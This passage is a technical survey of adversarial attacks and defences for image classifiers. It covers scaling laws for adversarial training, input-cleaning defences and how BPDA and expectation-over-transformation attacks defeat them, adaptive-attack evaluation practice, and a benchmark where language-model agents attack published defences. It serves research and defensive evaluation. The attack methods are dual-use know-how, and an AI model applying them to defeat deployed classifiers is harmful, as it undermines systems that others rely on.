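Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third remains no matter how large both become, and only better images can lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs on their best images, and fitted the two quality exponents to three other sets. The formula also predicted the losses on two held-out sets.

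The predictions were useful within the range tested. The fits implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computation, beat it by about a point. For the best results from a given amount of computation, the network and the dataset should each grow about threefold for every tenfold increase in computation.

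In the long-range forecast, training with perfect synthetic images would lower the loss to 0.53 after 10²⁵ operations, roughly ten thousand times as many as the record network's training used. The loss could never fall below 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Matching human accuracy, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

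The figure of 10³⁰ is much less certain than the diminishing returns it is based on. It extrapolates to a billion times the computation of the record run, using one family of networks and one training method. It also depends on when a curve that levels off near 90% will reach a target near 90%, so a small error in the plateau or the target changes the answer by many orders of magnitude, or makes the target unreachable.

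*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reported an even more pessimistic result from 320 CIFAR-10 networks. The experiments varied network size, loss, number of attack steps and length of training, with or without a million synthetic images. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew in proportion to computation^0.01. At that rate, starting from 60%, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy to only about 61.4%, and reaching 90% would take more than 10¹⁷ times as much.

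But Debenedetti and colleagues' runs covered only two orders of magnitude of computation, and the networks trained with synthetic images improved noticeably faster than the rest. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data along with the network, which probably explains much of their better return. Debenedetti and colleagues also got only 59.92% with a setup reported to reach 63.58%, although they had checked their code and settings carefully. Unknown details of training therefore made a larger difference than their law predicts from a tenfold increase in computation.

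Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found logarithmic gains in a different setting. They tested 36 ImageNet classifiers, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible changes such as overlaid geometric patterns, altered colours and artistic styles. A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a 3.16 percentage point drop in the attacks' success rate. However, larger datasets are usually used with larger networks. When they separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in network size for a drop of 12.5.

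These numbers can't be applied directly to adversarial training, because the attacks had no size limit and didn't use the networks' gradients, and the classifiers had not trained against attacks. The numbers do suggest that collecting more ordinary photographs is a slow route to robustness of any kind. Image quality also mattered. The most robust network had trained on 142 million curated images and slightly outperformed networks trained on about 155 times as many.

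### When the attack changes what the picture shows

Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that a perturbation within the radius never changes the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three team members then labelled the original images.

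The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, roughly 25 points below their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The claim that people, too, fail on about 10% of attacked images comes from this estimate.

A smaller number of images no longer fitted their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like that class. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

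The study had only three participants, all from the team whose result was at stake. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so perhaps a third of their errors on attacked images came from tiny pictures that were already hard to label. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, so the study provides little evidence of how people would fare against perturbations designed to fool them.

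Even if all 727 images counted as invalid really are, they explain only part of the gap. Removing them raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. People could still recognise the original class in the other 1,902 images, which make up nearly three-quarters of the network's failures. The close match between the human estimate and the plateau in the scaling law may also be a coincidence, since both figures are rough.

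Bartoldson and colleagues describe other experiments that support the finding that perturbations can sway people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary networks, and the resulting images lowered people's accuracy when they saw them only briefly. Given enough time, people generally recovered. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes to images influenced both human and machine perception. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) fooled people on the larger ImageNet pictures with small ℓ2 perturbations, more easily when the attacked network was adversarially trained. In that case extra time did not always help.

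Perturbations made for robust networks are therefore more likely to change what a person sees. This suggests that such networks rely more on the features people use, which is encouraging. But it also makes the benchmark less reliable as networks improve, because a growing share of the remaining "failures" may be images whose labels are no longer right. It also weakens the argument that robust classification must be possible because small perturbations never fool people.

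### Protection against one norm

All the CIFAR-10 figures above concern ℓ∞ perturbations. The ℓ1 norm, Σ|δᵢ|, limits the sum of all changes, so an attacker can concentrate them on a few values. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 4/255 can change each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by less than 0.016, while an ℓ1 attacker with radius 75 can turn 75 of them from fully dark to fully bright. Training against the ℓ∞ attacker never includes such examples.

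Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against ℓ∞ perturbations and then tested them with AutoAttack under three norms. The networks included ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-S, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Both normally begin by cutting the image into separate squares. Singh and colleagues also tried replacing that step with several layers of small, overlapping filters.

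| Network and first stage | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, separate squares | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, overlapping filters | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, separate squares | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, overlapping filters | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Robustness transferred fairly well to ℓ2 attacks and poorly to ℓ1 attacks. For ConvNeXt-T, the new first stage added only 0.9 points against the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but about 10 points against each of the other two. Poor transfer therefore depends partly on the network's design, and ranking networks by ℓ∞ accuracy alone would miss most of the improvement.

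A network can also train against several norms at once. Researchers then report union accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm. This can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised sub-networks and chooses among them for each image. Its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

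The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, more than twice the union figure. The comparison is rough because the networks and their training differ. Union figures also depend heavily on the radii. *S2O* (2026), for example, tests CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii of 2/255 and 0.5, and again with radii of 8/255 and 1.5.

Networks look less robust when they are tested against a wider range of attacks. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks tested under several norms. It also summarises MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 networks with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst case, accuracy fell below random guessing. This result depends on how strong the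 strongest attacks are, but it shows that a network with good average robustness can still fail almost completely against a particular attack.

### The cost in clean accuracy

An image that a network mislabels without any attack also counts against its robust accuracy. The record CIFAR-10 network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 clean test images, which is nearly a quarter of its 2,629 failures. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, whereas the best standard networks are close to 100%, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Clean errors are far more common on harder datasets. The leading CIFAR-100 network gets 75.22% of clean images right, and the best network in the ImageNet table above gets 72.7%.

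The trade-off model of Tsipras and colleagues predicts some loss of this kind, but it doesn't show that current networks have reached the limit. Singh and colleagues raised an ImageNet network's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 72.4% and its robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6% without changing its design or adding data. They started adversarial training from a network already trained in the standard way, altered the training images more heavily, and trained for 300 passes instead of 50. Since both accuracies rose, much of the original loss of clean accuracy must have come from poor training rather than an unavoidable conflict with robustness.

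## Denoising and compressing the input, and how such defences are tested

Adversarial training takes a great deal of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Another defence, which takes much less computation, treats the perturbation as noise and denoises each image before an ordinary network classifies it. If f is the network and g is the denoising step, the defended classifier computes f(g(x)) for an image x. Engineers have developed ways to denoise photographs over decades, so a designer can use an existing method as g and put it in front of any network.

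Most denoising methods assume that noise is independent of the image and of the classifier that will process it. An attacker chooses the perturbation to suit both, and can also tailor it to the preprocessing step g.

### What the methods do to an image

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to a whole number. Finer patterns generally have larger steps, because people barely notice changes in them. At quality 75 out of 100, the usual step for the finest brightness pattern is 50, so any strength below 25 becomes zero.

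Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in a block by 8 brightness steps. If the change is spread evenly over the 64 patterns, it changes the strength of each by 8, and rounding removes it from the finer patterns wherever the photograph has little detail. But if the attacker puts as much of the change as possible into the finest pattern, it changes that pattern's strength by about 53, which is enough to survive rounding.

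Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits, there are eight levels about 36 brightness steps apart, so most changes of 8 steps disappear and the rest become jumps of about 36 steps.

Total-variation denoising looks for an image z that stays close to the input x but has little fine variation, by minimising

‖z − x‖₂ + λ·TV(z).

In the simplest version, TV(z) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the amount of smoothing. A row of 100 pixels with the value 0.2 in the left half and 0.8 in the right half has a total variation of 0.6, all from one edge. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.03 along the row raises the total to about 6.5, so the method smooths away the alternation and keeps the edge. If the attacker instead brightens the whole right half by 0.03, the total rises only to 0.63, and most of the change remains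 after smoothing.

Wavelet thresholding splits an image into averages and differences at several scales. The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, turns neighbouring pixel values of 0.52 and 0.48 into an average of 0.50 and a half-difference of 0.02. If the threshold is 0.03, the method sets that half-difference to zero and both pixels become 0.50. A pair at 0.80 and 0.20 has a half-difference of 0.30 and stays as it is. The method then repeats this on the averages, which removes small differences at coarser scales.

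A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency in the image by S/(S + N), where S is the usual power of photographs at that frequency and N is the power of the noise. It keeps 90% of a frequency where S is nine times N, and 10% where N is nine times S. It has the smallest mean squared error of any linear filter if the noise is unrelated to the image and has the assumed power. An attacker can violate both conditions by concentrating the perturbation at frequencies the filter lets through.

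Random transformations crop, resize or shift the image differently each time, which is meant to disrupt perturbations tuned to exact pixel positions. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. The result contains none of the attacker's pixel values, but those values still determine which patches the method selects.

### The first results

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested random cropping, 3-bit rounding, JPEG at quality 75, total-variation denoising and quilting on ImageNet. For cropping, they averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops. Their total-variation method discarded a random half of the pixel values and reconstructed the simplest image consistent with the rest. Quilting built each image from 5 × 5 pixel patches taken from a database of a million.

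A ResNet-50 correctly classified 76% of clean images, but the attacks defeated it almost every time. Cleaning the adversarial images before classification brought accuracy back to 40–60% with random crops and 30–40% with total-variation denoising or quilting. Retraining the network on cleaned images helped much more, because it could learn to cope with the distortions that cleaning introduces. A network retrained on quilted images resisted 80–90% of the attacks made for the original network. The best combination of cleaning methods, used with a different network design, was about 71% accurate under attack and 75% on clean images.

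In a harder test, Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks themselves. The perturbations' ℓ2 length averaged 6% of the image's. The table also includes a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, which trains on FGSM examples made for more than one network.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
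| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the label. The cleaning methods seemed to defend against these two attacks and iterative FGSM far better than ensemble adversarial training did.

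But the attacker in these tests did not know about the cleaning step. Guo and colleagues computed each perturbation for f alone and then tested it on f(g(x)), a setting they called "gray-box". The ensemble-trained network had no component hidden from the attacker. In the total-variation row, one FGSM step did more damage than ten, which is also a warning sign because repeated steps should strengthen an attack aimed at the whole classifier.

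Guo and colleagues expected their best methods to remain difficult to attack even if the attacker knew about them. They argued that a strong cleaning step should be random and non-differentiable, so that an attacker can't compute a useful gradient through it. They thought median filtering would be weak because gradients pass through it easily.

### A zero gradient with an error nearby

A small example shows why blocking the gradient isn't enough. Take an image of 1,000 pixel values and a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearest of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. It then computes the score

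s(x) = Σ wᵢ·q(xᵢ),

where q is the rounding and each weight wᵢ is +1 or −1. The classifier is right when the score is positive, and for this image the score is 10.

The score changes only when some pixel crosses the midpoint between two levels. For almost every image, a tiny change to the pixels therefore has no effect, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. A typical random start changes the score by only about 1.5, so random starts hardly help and the image would count as robust under PGD.

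An attacker now moves every pixel by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score. The levels are 1/7 apart, so if the pixel values are spread evenly between levels, about 22% of the pixels cross a midpoint, and each of these lowers the score by 1/7. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.22 × 1/7, or about 31, to −21. Without rounding, it would fall by 1,000 × 8/255, which is also about 31. Rounding removed the change from most pixels but magnified it in the rest, so the classifier gained no robustness.

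The result would be different if few values lay near a midpoint, as in the MNIST digits that Schmidt and colleagues rounded.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general attack on such classifiers, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker uses the real q to compute the classifier's scores, but replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient. A cleaning step changes most images only slightly, so the simplest replacement is the identity, q(x) ≈ x. In the example, this gives a gradient of wᵢ for each pixel, and a single step of 8/255 against it produces the successful perturbation.

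In a deep network the gradient also depends on the activations, so the attacker keeps the real cleaning step when computing the scores and uses the smooth function only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function for both made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective. With BPDA, each gradient is slightly wrong and the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

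Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding makes the input change in jumps, which was meant to stop the network from behaving like a linear function. To compute a gradient, attackers replaced each jump with a ramp starting at the same value. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 50% under the designers' own attack to 0% under this one, at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

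### Averaging over random choices

Randomness causes a different problem for an attacker. If a defence crops the image at random, a gradient computed for one crop may be useless for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over all the random choices. For a network f and a random transformation t, it uses

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n)·Σₖ ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x)),

where t₁ to tₙ are independent random draws. The attacker makes new draws at every step, so the perturbation can't become tuned to a few of them.

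Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed a randomised defence for ImageNet networks. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 background, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack they tried used a small fixed set of these combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They thought that an attack covering many more would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which averages gradients over randomly drawn combinations. The precision of this average depends mainly on how many samples the attacker draws, not on how many combinations exist. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted it as successful on an image only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

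Stochastic activation pruning, another random defence, randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step and fixed a numerical problem that made the gradients explode, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at radius 0.031.

Randomness can still help if it makes the average prediction less sensitive to perturbations, but these two defences mainly made the gradient harder to estimate.

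### Two large re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were claimed to resist attackers who knew the whole classifier, but none had a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The new attacks stayed within the perturbation limits set in the original papers and defeated six of the seven completely. They only partially defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which uses an image generator and kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their results held up.

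| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest cleaning methods of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |

Athalye and colleagues attacked the defences of Guo and colleagues using expectation over transformation (EOT) for random cropping, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) with the identity function for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. They used both techniques against total-variation denoising and quilting, which are random and non-differentiable. At the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered, the attack made the network give a wrong label chosen in advance for every image, which is harder than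 causing any error. Guo and colleagues pointed out to them that quilting might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, but the defence would then depend on keeping that information secret.

Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training less effective. Robust accuracy was 30% with the two combined, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The encoding's designers had trained the network on examples from an attack that struggled with the encoding, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones. Their own results suggested that this attack was weak, since it left accuracy at 80% despite having full access to the network, while adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%.

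These findings changed how researchers test defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected 13 recent defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and defeated all of them. Most added no robustness, as the attacks reduced accuracy to that of an undefended network. One of the 13 was the k-winners-take-all network, which Croce and colleagues also defeated.

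This time the attackers needed no new techniques. Many papers had tested a new defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks whose loss was a poor measure of success. For example, if a defence uses a detector to reject suspicious images, an attack might maximise the classifier's loss minus a penalty for looking suspicious. The image with the highest score may be one that the classifier gets badly wrong but the detector easily catches. Even a perfect search would then return a failed attack, although an image that was only slightly misclassified but passed the detector would have succeeded.

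A simpler attack often worked better. In one, the attacker picks an ordinary image of another class and perturbs the input until its activations in some inner layer match those of that image. The later layers, and any detector that reads those activations, then respond as they would to the ordinary image. When a defence had many parts, Tramèr and colleagues often found that only one or two mattered and aimed the attack at those.

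Tramèr and colleagues also confirmed that a weak attack during training can undermine adversarial training. ME-Net, one of the defences that illustrate this, removes random pixels and fills them in again, much like the total-variation method of Guo and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues accept that another version of any of these ideas might add some robustness, but a designer who claims that it does has to show it with a strong adaptive attack.

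### Blurring and compression still have advocates

Despite these results, simple filters are still recommended as defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora, 2024) describes noise reduction, image compression and Gaussian blurring as effective countermeasures for the image classifier VGG16 against FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. On average, FGSM and PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 25%, and Carlini–Wagner lowered it by 35%.

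Those losses are surprisingly small, because PGD at the usual radii normally reduces the accuracy of a network with standard training to almost zero. Either the perturbations were much smaller than usual or the attacks were poorly tuned. A filter that restores accuracy after such an attack could fail completely against a stronger one.

The most informative test of a blurring defence is to run PGD on the blur and the network together. Gaussian blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it is linear, and an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. At each step, the attacker blurs the image, runs the network, computes the gradient at the blurred image and blurs that gradient too. PGD then searches for patterns broad enough to pass through the filter. This test takes little more computation than attacking the undefended network, and without it, results for a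 blurring defence are weak evidence of robustness.

### Language models as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. If that is true, testing will always depend on a few experts, who can't keep up with new defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could attack the defences instead.

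To build the benchmark, researchers searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most failed to run even after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 defences that the teachers of a course on evaluating robustness had rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

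A language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must perturb within a given limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its clean value. General-purpose coding agents defeated none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues wrote an agent program that divides the task into four steps. The figures below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real research code in the first version of the study.

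| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and obtain its scores | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Produce a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Produce a working PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures occurred before gradients became relevant. The agents struggled particularly with old software. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Gradient masking was also a serious obstacle. In one case the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. When real masking remained after the second step, the model never correctly identified a fix.

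The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the latest published results, from July 2025:

| Attacker | Course exercises defeated | Research code defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 defeated more than twice as many of the research defences as the other model. Newer models may well do better, since many of the failures came from difficulty handling awkward code, which models have quickly got better at.

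The percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of either the models or the defences. Some published attacks on these defences may have been in the models' training data, although giving a model the relevant attack paper did not improve its success rate much. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because the best adversarially trained networks keep well over half their clean accuracy under every known attack, and the benchmark includes at least one defence of this type. Carlini and colleagues also warn that defeating their copy of a defence doesn't show that the original fails, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

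Even so, a language model that defeats a third of published defences for a few dollars each would be useful to designers, who could run it before publication and easily verify any successful attack. A failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness, because the models often failed to run the code.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test starts with a precise claim, such as 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 against an attacker who has the code and weights. If the defence is randomised, the attacker may know how it makes its random choices but not the choices themselves. The claim should also state whether one wrong label counts as a failure or the defence must be wrong repeatedly. Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can submit inputs to it. Limiting the attacker's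 computing time makes little sense, because a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to defeat instead of one.

The attack must target the whole classifier, including any cleaning step, using BPDA or EOT where necessary, and it must come after the defence is final. If the designers change the defence in response to a successful attack, they need a new attack for the new version, since the old attack may fail for superficial reasons.

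When testers use several attacks, they should count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. If each of two attacks fools the classifier on a different 40% of images, testing with either one alone gives 60% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 20%.

A few inexpensive checks can reveal gradient masking, although passing them doesn't prove that there is none:

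- PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM.
- An attack that uses the network's gradients should beat one that sees only its outputs or relies on examples made for another network.
- Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations of an image should not find an error that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius should make the attack more successful, and with no limit at all it should succeed on every image, since the attacker could then replace the picture with one from another class.

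Designers who combine a cleaning step with adversarial training also need to test the same network with adversarial training alone. Without that comparison, thermometer encoding's robust accuracy of 30% would look like a modest success, even though removing the encoding raises it to about 50%.

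## Separating the perturbation by frequency or by sparse coding

A cleaning step helps a classifier only if it removes more of the perturbation than of the image. Blurring, JPEG compression and wavelet thresholding all rely on the assumption that some representation of an image puts the important content into a few coefficients and leaves most of the perturbation in the rest, which the designer can discard. Most attempts to find such a representation either separate the image by frequency, from coarse patterns to fine ones, or use sparse coding, which rebuilds the image from a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary.

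### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of alternating light and dark stripes. The spatial frequency f of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In a 32 × 32 image, f ranges from 0, a uniform tone, to 16, where neighbouring pixels alternate. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern, and a pattern's power is the square of its strength.

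In natural photographs, average power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. A pattern with 16 cycles across the image therefore has about 1/256 of the power of a pattern with one cycle. Skies, walls and roads produce strong, slow changes in brightness, while fine detail is comparatively faint. White noise, by contrast, has the same average power at every frequency.

A low-pass filter uses this difference by keeping the slow patterns and deleting the fast ones. A filter that keeps only patterns with at most 7 cycles in each direction retains 225 of the 1,024 patterns in each colour channel, or 22%. If the image's power follows the 1/f² rule exactly, this filter keeps about 77% of the image's variation around its average brightness but only 22% of the power of white noise.

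Classifiers can tolerate this loss. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network behind a filter of this width. It reached 92.35% clean accuracy, compared with 96.26% without the filter. Whether the filter stops an attack depends on which frequencies contain the perturbation's power and whether the attacker can shift that power to other frequencies.

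### Perturbations are not always high-frequency

Yin and colleagues measured the frequency content of adversarial perturbations by running PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaging the spectra of the successful perturbations. For a standard network, the perturbations had about the same strength at all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, whose power is concentrated at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had a spectrum much like that of the photographs. Many designers of filtering defences had instead assumed that perturbations consist mainly of fine patterns, because people can't see them.

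Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They added a single wave pattern of ℓ2 length 4 to 1,000 test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with random noise greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. These patterns were not optimised against the network, so an attacker who searches among low frequencies should easily find errors there. They conclude that JPEG compression, or any other method that only removes high frequencies, should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

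Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, searched for adversarial perturbations restricted to chosen frequencies. They used the 64 wave patterns that JPEG uses for an 8 × 8 block, numbered from coarse to fine. At each attack step they computed the gradient, deleted all but the chosen frequencies, and moved the pixels in the direction of what remained. Under ℓ∞, the attack uses only the sign of each value in the filtered gradient, which lets some power leak into other frequencies.

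The results depended on the dataset. Against a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best, and adversarial training reversed this. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which made them more robust at all frequencies without changing the pattern. Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour with other network designs and image sizes. They also found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations of the larger images, so an attacker can use them within the usual threat model.

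A training experiment suggests why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the frequency range during training, then tested on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little effect on the two ImageNet-based datasets. A network seems to be most vulnerable at the frequencies it uses to classify, which vary by dataset. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) likewise found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a network's sensitivity to particular frequencies depends on its dataset, training method and architecture.

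Maiya and colleagues say that one of their results contradicts Yin and colleagues. Their networks, trained against low-frequency attacks, resisted those attacks well. Yin and colleagues had trained a network on noise with the same spectrum as fog, and it did worse on foggy images but became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns. The two results are compatible if fog harms a classifier in ways that its average spectrum doesn't capture.

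### Why small filters favour fine patterns

The network's design also affects which frequencies it uses. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) traces part of the effect to the small filters in convolutional networks, which are often three pixels wide.

Over three pixels, a wave with one cycle across the image looks almost the same as a wave with two. A filter three pixels wide therefore can't respond to one and ignore the other, and its response must spread over a wide range of frequencies. The Fourier uncertainty principle states this limit generally: a pattern confined to a small area can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. Most frequencies in an image are high, so the filter's response includes many high ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues extended an earlier theorem about linear networks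 to show that confining the filters to a small area shifts the learned function towards high frequencies.

They tested this by hiding a faint pattern, different for each class, in all the CIFAR-10 training and test images. A network that detected the pattern could classify almost perfectly. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers, which score between 35% and 41% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

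| Network | Pattern at low frequencies | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared across the image | 100.0% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Filters as wide as the image, shared | 100.0% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Small filters, different at each position | 100.0% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

Only the network that applied the same small filters everywhere made much use of the middle and high frequencies. This bias therefore requires both small filters and shared ones, which are standard in image classifiers. It also requires suitable data, because the networks' perturbations showed no such difference on MNIST, which has little useful fine detail. This dependence on data fits the results of Maiya and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 networks have small shared filters but were most sensitive to lower frequencies on ImageNet.

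Changing a network's architecture can shift its adversarial perturbations to lower frequencies without making it harder to fool. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that perturbations for vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions, had more power at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18. Replacing the one convolution-like layer at the transformers' input lowered the frequencies further. PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network, which suggests that high-frequency sensitivity is not the root of the problem.

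### How much a low-pass filter can gain

An attacker who knows about a low-pass filter can put the whole perturbation into the frequencies it passes. The filter still helps if the network is less sensitive to those frequencies than to the ones the filter removes, and a rough calculation shows how much it helps.

The filter that keeps 22% of the patterns can be placed in front of a standard network without retraining. If the network's gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies, as the PGD perturbations suggest, the part that passes through the filter has 22% of the squared length and therefore √0.22, or 47%, of the length. An ℓ2 attack of a given size then changes the loss about half as much as it would without the filter. The same factor applies under ℓ∞ if the gradient resembles random noise.

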